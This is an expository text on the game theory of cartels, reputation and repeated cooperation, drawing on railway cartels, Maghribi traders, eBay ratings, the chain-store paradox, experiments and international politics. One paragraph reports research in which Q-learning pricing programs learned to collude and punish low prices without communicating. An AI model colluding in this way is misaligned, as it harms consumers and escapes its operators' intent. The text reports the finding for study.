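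The Joint Executive Committee, an unusually well documented cartel of three to five American railways, carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast from 1880 to 1886. It was legal because Congress did not pass the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law, until 1890. The committee set an official rate, which averaged about 25 cents per 100 pounds, and gave each railway a share of the traffic. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that every wagon had its owner's name painted on it, so anyone could count how much grain each railway was moving, but nobody could see whether a railway had secretly promised a shipper a discount. In Green and Porter's model, firms see the price but not the quantities. The railways saw the reverse, but had the same difficulty telling cheating from bad luck.

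Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether changes in cost and demand alone could explain weekly prices and shipments. He rejected that hypothesis in favour of one in which the railways switched between colluding and competing. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, report that his method classified 246 of the 328 weeks as stable. All the price wars fell in 1881, 1882, 1884 and 1885. According to press reports at the time, only 203 weeks were stable.

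Prices were substantially higher in the stable weeks, but estimates of how successful the collusion was differ widely. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) put Porter's estimate for stable weeks at 0.34, on a scale where 0 is a price equal to cost and 1 is the monopoly price. This assumes that the railways charged cost during the price wars. A one-shot game in which firms chose quantities instead of prices would produce about the same figure. A different estimate of how strongly shippers responded to price raises the figure to 0.85. On either estimate, the forecast that prices would equal cost was wrong for about three quarters of the period.

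The cause of the wars is less certain. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found some support for Green and Porter's account. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, he tried four measures of whether one railway's share of traffic was suspiciously large or small. He found evidence that unexpected changes in demand set off wars, but little evidence that suspicious shares did. Mariuzzo and Walsh reach the same conclusion using errors in the grain market's own forecasts of New York prices. We would expect this pattern if wars begin without any cheating. It doesn't prove that nobody cheated, since a railway's share also moves for innocent reasons, and those movements could hide the effect of a modest discount.

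In Green and Porter's model, repeated price wars keep a cartel going. Economists had usually taken such wars as a sign that a cartel was breaking down and that a government need not intervene. An official who saw each war as a return to competition would make the same mistake as Dresher and Flood, who counted 100 plays as 100 separate trials.

Computer programs can learn this behaviour without being told to. In 2021 Emilio Calvano and three co-authors reported on Q-learning programs, the trial-and-error learners described earlier, that played a version of Green and Porter's game. The programs could not communicate, but after long training they colluded, and they responded to low prices with price wars that were harsh at first and then faded. Both overproduction and weak demand set off the wars. It's unclear how often this would happen in a real market. Kasberger and colleagues' programs,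 which belong to the same family, usually cooperated less than people did.

### When partners change

So far, the person who was cheated has also been the one who punishes the cheat. Now suppose four traders form new pairs at random for each deal, and each knows only what happened in his own deals. A cheat may not meet his victim again for some time, and the other two traders don't know he cheated.

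The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that such a group can still sustain honesty by contagion. Anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating everyone he deals with, and so do his victims, until the whole group is cheating. With the two traders' payoffs, the first cheat gains 45 at once. In the next deal he has one chance in three of meeting his victim again and earning 30, and two chances in three of meeting someone who is still honest and earning 120. He can expect 90, compared with 75 if he had stayed honest. But if he and his victim each meet one of the other two, all four are cheating by the following deal, and he earns 30 from then on. Honesty is the better choice if δ is at least 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a fixed pair. In a group of 1,000, cheating takes about ten rounds to reach most people, and the threshold rises to about 0.93.

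The threat must also be believable. A patient victim might prefer to absorb the loss, because spreading the cheating will eventually hurt him too. Kandori's result therefore requires the loss from being cheated (ℓ) to be large enough that people who expect to meet a cheat would rather cheat than be honest. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that players who are patient enough can cooperate whatever the payoffs, for example by letting a public random event decide when everyone makes a fresh start.

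Contagion is also fragile, because one person who always cheats will eventually ruin cooperation for everyone. Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that nobody can rule out a few such people in a large society. He argues that once a model allows for even a little of this uncertainty, communities need sanctions aimed at the individual offender, which require a good deal of information and communication.

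Traders can get this information from a shared record. Suppose every trader checks each new partner's history, is honest with those who have been honest, and cheats those who have cheated. The critical δ is then 0.5 again, even if no two traders ever meet twice.

The result depends on partners consulting the record. If a share r of them look, a trader whose record shows cheating earns 30 from each of those and 120 from each of the others, who trust him. When half of them look, he averages 75, the same as an honest trader, so the record deters nobody, however patient. When more than half look, honesty earns at least as much as cheating if δ is at least 1/(2r), which is 0.67 when three quarters of partners look and 0.83 when 60 per cent do. A fixed partner who rarely notices cheating can still deter a patient trader, because once he notices, he never trusts the cheat again, whereas a stranger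 who doesn't look starts by trusting him.

If a record lists only acts, a trader who cheats a known cheat gets the same mark as someone who cheats an honest partner, and the next person to look him up will punish him for it. Wolitzky notes that how much cooperation is possible often depends on whether players see only what a partner did or also the context, or something like the partner's social standing.

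Laboratory evidence suggests that records help but do not replace a lasting relationship. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment by Gary Bolton and colleagues in which buyers decided whether to send money and sellers then decided whether to ship. Trust and honesty both rose when subjects could see each other's past play, but they were higher still when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly.

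Wolitzky also describes evidence from communities without formal records. In an experiment in Kampala, Uganda, people dividing a sum of money were no more generous to members of their own ethnic group than to others when the recipient could not tell who they were, but substantially more generous when the recipient could. The researchers concluded that people expected sanctions from within the group, though wanting to look good in front of people they might know would produce the same result. In two shantytowns in Lima, Peru, residents were better able to borrow from each other when chains of acquaintances connected them, and the strength of a chain depended largely on its weakest link. This fits the idea that each person in the chain vouches for the next and would lose a friendship if the borrower didn't repay.

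### The Maghribi traders

The best-known and most disputed historical example of enforcement by a community involves eleventh-century Jewish merchants with roots in the Maghreb, in North Africa. They sent goods around the Mediterranean and relied on agents in distant ports to sell them. An agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Many of the merchants' letters survive in the Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded papers in a synagogue.

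The economic historian Avner Greif argued in works from 1989 onwards that these merchants formed a coalition. Members hired each other as agents, exchanged news about their conduct by letter, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. Cheating a known cheat did not count as an offence, so a list of who had cheated would not be enough to identify offenders without also recording whom they had cheated and whether that person was a known cheat.

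A merchant who needs an agent in Sicily once every three years has little power over that agent, since δ would be only 0.38 at the invented rates used earlier. Thirty-six such merchants acting together would have much more power, because they would give the agent a deal every month and raise δ to 0.97.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected this account in 2012. They reexamined the cases Greif had cited and concluded that none showed a coalition at work. In their view, the merchants did business with outsiders and used courts and legal contracts alongside informal pressure. Greif replied the same year that many of the lawsuits they mentioned had nothing to do with long-distance trade and that, judging by the documents as a whole, courts played only a marginal role in controlling agents.

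Both sides accept that a merchant's reputation mattered, but they disagree about whether merchants whom an agent had never harmed would punish him as a common policy. The letters are poor evidence on this because an effective threat is seldom carried out, so boycotts would be rare whether the coalition was very effective or did not exist. Even a clear boycott would be ambiguous, since a merchant might avoid a known cheat only because he expected to be cheated himself. The most useful evidence would be a record of a merchant turning away an agent he still expected to serve him well, and saying he did so because of what the agent had done to somebody else.

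### Ratings on eBay

eBay, the online auction site, used a score instead of merchants' letters. Buyers usually pay first and have to trust the seller to send what he described. At the time of the studies below, buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale. The seller's listings showed his score, which was the number of people who had rated him positively minus the number who had rated him negatively.

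Sellers with good scores may also write better listings or stock better goods, so comparing different sellers can't isolate the effect of the score. Resnick and colleagues avoided this by having one person sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author, was a vintage postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He prepared 200 pairs of similar lots and offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under one of seven new names. In the 198 pairs left after a pricing error, he sold 63 per cent of the lots under his established name and 56 per cent under the new ones. The researchers estimated that buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1 per cent more.

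The public score may not account for all of that. About 24 per cent of the bids on the established seller's lots came from people who had rated him before, compared with 11 per cent for the new names, so some buyers may have been relying on their own experience with him.

At the median price of $14.99, the premium is about $1.23 per sale. A seller who kept the money for one such lot and sent nothing would be worse off after losing the premium on about a dozen later sales. That isn't many for a dealer who lists dozens of items a week. But one complaint hardly changes a score of 2,000, so the premium should discourage repeated cheating more than a single instance.

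The second experiment tested what bad ratings do to a new seller. The researchers gave three of the new names one or two negative ratings, saying that goods were not as described or were in worse condition than listed. Swanson then sold 35 more pairs of lots. The names with negative ratings sold 40 per cent of their lots and the clean names sold 46 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The clean names did not get higher prices either.

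Buyers had good reason to care about a bad rating. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no others received a neutral or negative rating in 0.7 per cent of later sales. The rate was 2.5 per cent for sellers with the same number of positive ratings and one earlier neutral or negative rating. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never clicked through to the details and saw only the net score, which was nearly the same for both names. If so, r was too low for the record to work, even though it was accurate and open to everyone. They cite early work by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. But the experiment was small, and buyers may have distrusted the complaints because they came from accounts with no ratings of their own.

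A seller with a bad score can also register again under a new name. If buyers gave newcomers the same terms as established sellers, he would lose nothing by cheating and starting afresh. Wolitzky describes a remedy called dues, in which newcomers accept worse terms at first. Suppose each new trader must accept being cheated in his first deal. A trader who cheats and returns under a new name gains 45 and loses 60 in the next deal, so he does at least as well by staying honest if δ is at least 0.75. The lower sales and prices under Swanson's new names may be dues of this kind.

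Ratings are reliable only if people are willing to give them honestly. About half of eBay's buyers left a rating, though they gained nothing by it, and only about 1 per cent of the ratings that sellers received were negative. Some dissatisfied buyers probably kept quiet for fear of a bad rating in return. Wolitzky reports strong evidence that sellers retaliated in 2006 and 2007. Sellers tended to rate buyers shortly after the buyers rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay removed this threat by barring sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

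Bad ratings seem to hurt established sellers. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) tracked individual eBay sellers over time. Sellers' weekly sales were growing by 5 per cent before their first negative rating and shrinking by 8 per cent afterwards. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and did much less damage. Without a controlled experiment, it is harder to tell whether the first rating caused the drop in sales, since worsening service could have caused both. The later ratings may have come faster because a seller with a damaged reputation had less left to protect, or because buyers who saw one complaint were more willing to make another.

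Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received negative ratings more often just before they left than over their careers as a whole. Some of them may have been failing. But we would also expect this pattern if sellers had privately decided to quit and took less care over their last orders.

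## Checking what others will infer about you

People who know exactly what someone did must still infer what he will do next. A trader who replaces a damaged parcel may be honest by nature, or he may be protecting future business and ready to cheat once there is none left to protect. His reputation is what others believe about him based on such acts. If a good reputation brings better treatment, he may gain by acting against his immediate interest.

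### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten described a game about a firm that wants a reputation for toughness. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. One local competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open a rival shop. If a competitor enters, the chain can either share the market or start a price war. Everyone sees each decision as it happens.

| What happens in a town | Competitor's payoff | Chain's payoff |
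|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| He enters and the chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| He enters and the chain fights | 0 | 0 |

A competitor gains 1 by entering if the chain shares the market and loses 1 if the chain starts a price war. He should therefore enter if he thinks the chance of a price war is below one half.

Backward induction starts from the last town, where the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. A price war in the 19th town can't change that, so the chain shares there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. All 20 competitors enter, and the chain earns 40.

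Selten accepted the proof but would not have followed it in the chain's place. *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes him as saying "I would follow deterrence theory", meaning that he would fight early entrants and share only in the last few towns. If the threat keeps everyone out of the first 17 towns, the chain earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. The chain can also come out ahead after several price wars. In an example from *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986), it fights the first seven competitors and the next nine stay out. It has then earned 45, more than the 40 it would get from sharing in all 20 towns, with four towns left.

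Selten reported that most people shared his inclination, and that mathematically trained people recognised the logic of the proof but refused to accept it as a guide to practice. Suehiro (末廣, 2003), in *チェーンストア・パラドックスとは何か* ("What is the chain-store paradox?"), objects that how people behave is a question for observation, but Selten's evidence consisted of his own reflection and the answers of friends and colleagues.

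The proof also depends on how players react to moves that the theory rules out. The eighth competitor in Trockel's example has just watched seven price wars that should not have happened under the theory. He can dismiss them as errors and enter, or he can conclude that he was wrong about what kind of player the chain is. As Suehiro explains, Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome. Robert Stalnaker and Joseph Halpern then showed that this outcome can fail to occur unless players keep their expectations about later moves after seeing an unexpected one.

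### What a small doubt does

Two papers in the same 1982 journal issue showed why competitors might change their expectations. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) observe that competitors can't be certain of the chain's payoffs, since its costs may be unusually low or its managers may enjoy a fight. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) use a similar idea in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. According to Trockel, Kreps and Wilson's tough chain prefers to fight, while Milgrom and Roberts's can do nothing else. Game theorists call a player who would always act in one fixed way, whatever the payoff, a commitment type. Because competitors don't know which kind of chain they face, an ordinary chain with Selten's payoffs can fight to pass for a tough one.

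The analysis again starts from the last town. An ordinary chain shares the market there, so the last competitor stays out only if he thinks the chain is more than 50% likely to be tough.

In the second-to-last town, an ordinary chain might fight to deter the last competitor. If it always fought, he would learn nothing from a price war, and he would enter anyway if he doubted that the chain was tough. If it never fought, a price war would prove that the chain was tough, so an ordinary chain would gain by fighting. In equilibrium, an ordinary chain fights just often enough for a price war to raise the last competitor's belief that the chain is tough to one half. If that belief starts at p, the overall chance of a price war is 2p. The competitor in this town therefore stays out if 2p is above one half, or p above one quarter.

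The threshold halves again with each earlier town. With n towns left, including the current one, a competitor stays out if he thinks the chance that the chain is tough is above bⁿ, where b is the chance of a price war at which he is indifferent between entering and staying out. With Selten's payoffs, b is one half.

Suppose competitors begin with a doubt of one in 1,000. That is more than (½)¹⁰, or 1/1,024, but less than (½)⁹, or 1/512.

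| Towns left | Chance that the chain would fight | Competitor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | 100% | Stays out |
| 10 | 51% | Stays out |
| 9 | 26% | Enters |

The chain keeps the first 11 of its 20 towns to itself. It can expect 5 in each of these and an average of 2 in each of the other nine, or 73 in total, compared with 40 under Selten's proof. Since nobody enters the first 11 towns, the chain fights no price wars there and competitors learn nothing about it. The tenth competitor from last still thinks the chance of a tough chain is only one in 1,000, but he stays out because he thinks even an ordinary chain might well fight. If an ordinary chain shared the market once, everyone would know that it was ordinary, and every later competitor would enter.

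With nine towns left, an ordinary chain usually gives way. If it fights, competitors raise their belief from one in 1,000 to one in 256, which leaves the next competitor exactly undecided. Each further price war doubles that belief.

A chain with 1,000 towns would also be exposed only in the last nine. Competitors' gains from entry matter more than the number of towns. If they had so much to gain that only a 90 per cent chance of a price war would deter them, a doubt of one in 1,000 would protect the chain until 65 towns were left. With gains that large, a chain with only 20 towns would deter nobody.

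Kreps and Wilson also relax some of their assumptions. For fighting to pay, the chain must care enough about later towns. A price war loses it 2 today, and each competitor it keeps out later is worth 3, so it must value the next town at 40 per cent or more of the present one. Competitors must also read a price war as a sign of toughness. In another equilibrium, with only two towns, the last competitor would take a price war as a sign of weakness, so the chain never fights. Kreps and Wilson reject this equilibrium as not very sensible, because a tough chain has at least as much reason to fight as an ordinary one.

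Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that the chain can keep competitors out even if every one of them knows it is ordinary. As long as each competitor is unsure whether the others know this, he can expect the chain to fight him to deter them, so he stays out.

The chain does worse if it faces a single rival that has many chances to enter and might also be tough. Both sides then have a reputation to protect. Each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in, and in every round there is a small chance that one of them does. Two ordinary firms can lose money this way even if each is almost certain from the start that the other is ordinary.

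### Imitating an honest trader

Both pairs of economists then applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) replaces the tough chain with a player who can only follow tit-for-tat.

Suppose the two traders know that they will deal exactly ten times, and the second thinks there is a small chance that the first is a tit-for-tat player. The first is in fact selfish. If he cheats in the first deal, he reveals this, and backward induction then leads both to cheat for the rest of the series, so he earns 390 in total. If he instead imitates tit-for-tat, and both stay honest for seven deals and cheat in the last three, he earns 615. The second trader may well suspect the imitation, but honest parcels are worth the same to him either way.

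Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. They also give a simpler limit for equilibria that the two players could not both improve on. With the traders' payoffs, a 10 per cent chance of a tit-for-tat player limits cheating to the last 56 deals, and a 1 per cent chance limits it to the last 536. In a series of 10,000 deals, a 1 per cent chance would therefore keep both traders honest for at least the first 9,464.

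These limits are loose. In an example where one player is certain to play tit-for-tat, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although it should happen only in the last one. For a series as short as ten deals, the theorem doesn't guarantee any honesty.

Whether doubt leads to cooperation also depends on what the doubt is about and whether both traders have it. Suppose the second trader doesn't suspect the first of following tit-for-tat, but thinks the first might prefer mutual honesty to cheating an honest partner. If only the second trader has this doubt, both still cheat throughout. If each has it about the other, they are honest until near the end in one equilibrium but cheat throughout in another.

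### Testing the theory with a computer partner

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the four economists' theory by changing people's beliefs about their opponents. Everyone made 200 choices. One group, called Partners, played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new opponent for each game. Another, called Strangers, played 200 single rounds. Two more groups played ten-round games like the Partners, but knew there was a chance that their opponent was a computer playing tit-for-tat. That chance was 50 per cent in one group and 0.1 per cent in the other.

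In Embrey and colleagues' summary of the results, people with a 50 per cent chance of meeting the computer cooperated most and Strangers cooperated least. The Partners and the 0.1 per cent group were in between, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. By the end of the session, more than 60 per cent of people in all three groups with ten-round games cooperated in the first round. The cooperation rate stayed above half for at least six rounds and fell below 10 per cent in the last.

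A small chance of meeting the computer seems to have added nothing to the doubts that people already had about each other. Those doubts were reasonable, because the Strangers, who could not build a reputation, cooperated at a steady rate through all 200 rounds. Andreoni and Miller conclude that a significant number of people are "altruistic types" and that the reputations in the repeated games were well deserved. In 1996, Russell Cooper and three co-authors found some cooperation in single games and more in ten-round games, and similarly concluded that neither reputation nor altruism alone could explain all of it.

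The theory predicts that even beginners will cooperate and then defect near the end, but in the fixed-length games described earlier, people learned this pattern only with practice.

In a 2015 experiment, Cox and co-authors tested whether cooperation depends on uncertainty about a partner's type. One player in each pair moved first, and the researchers showed some first movers how their partner had behaved in an earlier experiment. If people needed that uncertainty to cooperate, this information should have reduced cooperation, but cooperation increased. A good record can encourage a first mover, so the result is stronger evidence against the idea that people need uncertainty to cooperate than against the idea that they care about reputation.

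The commitment types seem to be common. Mao and co-authors had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Players began defecting earlier as they gained experience, but this shift had mostly stopped by the end of the first week. About 40 per cent of the players never defected first, even when this significantly reduced their earnings. In such a group, the chance of meeting a cooperative partner is much larger than the tiny probability the theory requires.

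### How quickly observers become convinced

Kreps and Wilson's calculation assumes a particular number of towns and only two possible types of chain. In 1989 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a more general result about a long-run player, who plays many rounds, and a series of short-run players, who each play one round and can see what happened in earlier ones. Suppose that the chain keeps meeting new competitors indefinitely, and that they initially believe there is a 1 per cent chance that it is a type that always fights.

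A competitor enters only if he thinks the chance of a price war is below one half. A tough chain is certain to fight, so if the chain does fight, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, implies that the belief that it is tough must at least double. Starting from 1 per cent, the belief rises to at least 2 per cent after one such price war, and to at least 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 per cent after the next five. By then the chance that the chain is tough is enough on its own to deter the next competitor. The chain therefore has to fight at most six times, whatever other types competitors imagine and whichever equilibrium they are in.

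The same calculation works for other starting beliefs and for competitors who are harder to deter.

| Starting belief in the tough type | Most price wars if a 50% chance deters | Most price wars if only a 90% chance deters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 21 |
| 1% | 6 | 43 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 65 |

The figures in the bottom row match the number of exposed towns in Kreps and Wilson's model, because both come from how fast a price war can raise the competitors' belief.

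Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how much the chain values the future. At worst, the chain earns nothing while fighting the first six competitors and then earns 5 in every later town. That outcome is worth an average of 4.7 per town if δ is 0.99 and 2.7 if δ is 0.9, compared with 2 from always sharing. Below a δ of about 0.86, the theorem no longer guarantees that fighting beats sharing, although fighting may still be better.

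The theorem can't help a player whom nobody would believe. If competitors are certain that no chain would fight for its own sake, the probability they give to such a chain starts at zero, and doubling it any number of times still gives zero. The observers must also respond in a way that helps the player. In the two traders' game, a trader who meets a new partner for every deal would gain nothing by convincing them all that he is honest, because each of them would earn 120 by cheating him.

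### When a reputation fades

The discussion so far has assumed that observers see exactly what the long-run player did. In 2004 Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson asked what happens when observers get only an imperfect signal, such as a complaint that could be due to cheating or to an accident.

Suppose, with invented figures, that buyers believe a seller either always deals honestly or always cheats. They complain after 5 per cent of honest deliveries and 50 per cent of bad ones. If they are 99.9 per cent sure that he is honest, one complaint lowers their confidence only to 99.0 per cent. A selfish seller with this reputation loses very little by cheating once, so he is tempted to cheat occasionally. But if he cheats in one deal out of five, complaints follow 14 per cent of his deals instead of 5 per cent, and over several hundred deals buyers will notice the difference.

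Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that, under fairly general conditions, this process eventually destroys any reputation for conduct that the player would not choose if observers were certain of his type. Observers learn what he is really like, and play settles into an equilibrium of the ordinary game. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result because the reputation may last a long time, and a patient seller can earn most of what he will ever earn before he loses it.

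A good reputation seems to last only if something keeps others uncertain about you. If a shop could change owners without its customers knowing, the current owner has to keep earning their trust. Showing only recent ratings has a similar effect, because a seller's good conduct long ago can't offset new complaints.

### When looking good does harm

Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki's 2003 paper *Bad Reputation* describes a more troubling case. A motorist brings a mechanic a car that is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a crooked one always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs a mechanic has done but not which ones the cars needed.

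Suppose, again with invented figures, that the right repair is worth 50 to the motorist, the wrong one −70, and staying at home 0. A visit to a crooked mechanic is then worth −10 to him on average. If honest mechanics always did the right repair, motorists would be willing to come as long as the chance that a mechanic was crooked was below 83 per cent.

Suppose the chance that a mechanic is a crook starts at 30 per cent. An honest mechanic replaces an engine half the time and a crook always does, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is a crook. The chance rises to 46, 63 and 77 per cent after one, two and three replacements in a row. A fourth would raise it to 87 per cent, and nobody would come back.

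An honest mechanic who has replaced three engines in a row gets another car that needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he loses all his future business. If he does a tune-up, he harms this customer but proves that he isn't a crook, since crooks never do tune-ups. He does the tune-up if he values the next customer at 71 per cent or more of the present one. Motorists can foresee that after three replacements even an honest mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs. That is worth −10 to them on average, so they stay away.

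But if they stay away after three, an honest mechanic who has done two faces the same choice with his next customer, so motorists also stay away after two. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so even the first motorist never comes. An honest mechanic who cared only about the present customer would have done good business, at least until he happened to get several worn-out engines in a row.

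The damage arises because the mechanic wants to avoid being mistaken for a crook, whereas the chain gains by being mistaken for a tough competitor. The only act that sets the mechanic apart from a crook is sometimes bad for the customer. A doctor who avoids a necessary but suspicious-looking treatment, or an adviser who softens a correct but unwelcome recommendation, may be in a similar position. Ely and Välimäki also showed that a lasting relationship can prevent the loss, because a motorist who owns the same car for years has his own reasons to keep coming back while he learns about the mechanic.

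### Whether governments judge each other by past conduct

These models assume that observers revise their beliefs as the mathematics requires. The longest-running debate over whether they do concerns governments, which have often fought to protect their reputations. In March 1965 John McNaughton, an American assistant secretary of defense, wrote that 70 per cent of the American aim in Vietnam was to avoid a humiliating defeat that would harm the country's reputation as a guarantor. That was a bad reason to fight if other governments would not have concluded from a defeat that American guarantees were unreliable.

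Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that a state rarely gets a reputation for weakness among its enemies, however often it retreats. He drew on psychological research into how people explain conduct, and on the diplomatic crises before the First World War. In his account, people attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they like to circumstances. A government therefore sees an adversary that stands firm as resolute, but thinks one that backs down had no choice.

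Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He examined how German leaders judged Britain and France before the Second World War, and how American and British officials judged the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials did not conclude that his threats were empty, because they considered what the Soviet Union could do and what it had at stake. The leaders and officials Press studied reasoned much like the competitors in Selten's proof, who ask only whether a price war would be profitable for the chain today.

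Even Press's own cases contain some evidence on the other side. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that his enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had given way over Czechoslovakia the year before. Press replies that German assessments as a whole were about military strength. Leaders may also say such things to encourage a doubtful audience.

How much a retreat should change an observer's belief that a state is resolute depends on how often a resolute state would also retreat. Suppose the observer starts with a belief of 50 per cent, and that resolute states back down in 30 per cent of crises, because the issue isn't worth a war, while others do so in 60 per cent. One retreat should then lower the belief to 33 per cent, and a second to 20 per cent. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single retreat lowers it to zero, because a tough chain never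 gives way. If Mercer is right that enemies blame every retreat on circumstances, it stays at 50. The two theories therefore disagree about how much a retreat matters, and a finding that retreats matter less than McNaughton feared would not show that they don't matter at all.

Case studies of international crises may also be biased toward cases where reputation failed to deter. In the chain-store example, competitors enter only in the last nine towns, where they think the chain will probably give way. A historian who studied only those towns would find that the chain's reputation had deterred nobody, and would miss the 11 towns where it had kept competitors out. Similarly, governments that fear an opponent's resolve tend not to start a crisis, so those cases are left out of the sample.

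Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo made this objection in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They used statistical records of military disputes to study which states other governments challenge in the first place, instead of what leaders say once a crisis has begun. States that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new ones, even after the researchers controlled for differences in power and other circumstances. A reputation for weakness would produce this result, but a vulnerability that the data don't measure, such as a divided government, could also lead some states both to retreat and to attract challenges.

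Experiments can avoid that problem by randomly assigning a fictional state's past conduct. Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth ran two survey experiments, published in 2018, one of them about a conflict between the United States and China. They found that a country's past conduct had a large effect on how resolute people thought it was. A smaller, moderate part of the reputation belonged to the individual leader, and this part mattered more when the leader had more influence over the decision. A new leader can therefore expect to inherit much, but not all, of a predecessor's reputation.

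In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Joshua Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo varied many features of a dispute at once and asked members of the public which country would stand firm. Respondents relied on military strength and on what was at stake, as Press would expect, but also on past actions. These experiments show that people infer resolve from past actions when given a short summary of them. Leaders have intelligence reports, advisers and much more to lose, and may weigh the same facts differently.

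Separatist movements come closest to Selten's game, since one government may face several regions that could each demand independence. Barbara Walter found in 2006 that governments were less likely to make concessions to one movement when their country contained more ethnic groups that might follow its example. These governments behaved as though they had a reputation to protect. Erika Forsberg tested whether territorial concessions to one group set off new separatist conflicts in a study published in 2013, and found no such effect within countries. Governments may grant concessions mainly where they expect no imitators, which would hide the effect. Otherwise, some governments have been fighting to deter groups that were judging their own chances on other grounds.

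## When one side plays once and the other plays many times

In the chain-store game, the chain meets twenty competitors, but each competitor meets the chain only once. Many real disputes are unequal in the same way. Someone hurt in a car accident may make one large insurance claim in a lifetime, against an insurer that handles thousands every year. Only the insurer has to consider future claims when deciding how to handle this one.

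### One-shotters and repeat players in court

The legal scholar Marc Galanter divided litigants into one-shotters and repeat players in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). His ideal repeat player has fought many similar cases and expects to fight more, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. Insurers, prosecutors and finance companies come close to this ideal. Accident victims, divorcing spouses and most people accused of crimes are one-shotters. Galanter treats the two types as ends of a scale, with many litigants in between.

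Galanter separates what a case pays now from its effect on the rules that courts will apply later. A one-shotter cares only about the first, while a repeat player may give up money today for a better rule. He cites Stewart Macaulay's research on American carmakers, whose dealers could sue them under the Good Faith Act. A carmaker could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000. The extra $30,000 is well spent if it wins a ruling that saves $500 in each of more than 60 later cases. The dealer wants his money and gains nothing from those later cases.

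The same reasoning can lead a repeat player to avoid court. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer faces a claim for $10,000 and has an 80 per cent chance of losing. A defeat would set a precedent that adds $1,000 to each of 100 later claims. Going to court would cost the insurer $88,000 on average, before legal fees. A claimant who thinks only about this case expects $8,000 from the court, so he will accept $10,000, and no precedent is set. Galanter therefore expects precedents to favour repeat players, who fight the cases likely to produce rules that help them and settle the rest. He adds that legal tradition and judges' own views also shape the rules.

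The insurer saves less if others learn what it paid. Galanter had heard that settlements in car-injury cases act somewhat like precedents, because claimants' lawyers share information.

Repeat players can also take risks that one-shotters can't. A claimant with an even chance of winning $100,000 may accept $35,000 because he can't afford to end up with nothing. An insurer with hundreds of such claims would pay an average of about $50,000 each if they all went to court, so it saves about $15,000 on each claimant who settles. The insurer also has a reputation for bargaining hard, which makes its refusals to offer more easier to believe.

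One-shotters have an advantage of their own. Someone who will never deal with an opponent again can do as much harm as possible without fear of reprisal. If he has the resources to do damage and seems angry enough to use them, the other side may pay him to stop.

A repeat player's employees may also have goals that differ from its long-run interests. Insurers sometimes take large claims to court when settling would be better for the company, because an employee who approves a large settlement risks his career.

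### Do repeat players win more often?

Repeat players usually do better in court than one-shotters. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* summarises earlier research on American trial courts, in which governments generally did better than businesses and businesses did better than individuals. In the federal courts of appeals between 1925 and 1988, repeat players with strong organisations were much more likely to win than one-shotters with fewer resources.

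These results fit Galanter's theory, but wealth and better lawyers could also produce them. Bradt and Rave (2019) read Galanter as saying that repeat play is the more important advantage. Win rates alone can't confirm that, because most American repeat players are also rich. Repeat players that settle their weak cases will win more of the rest, even if the courts give them no advantage.

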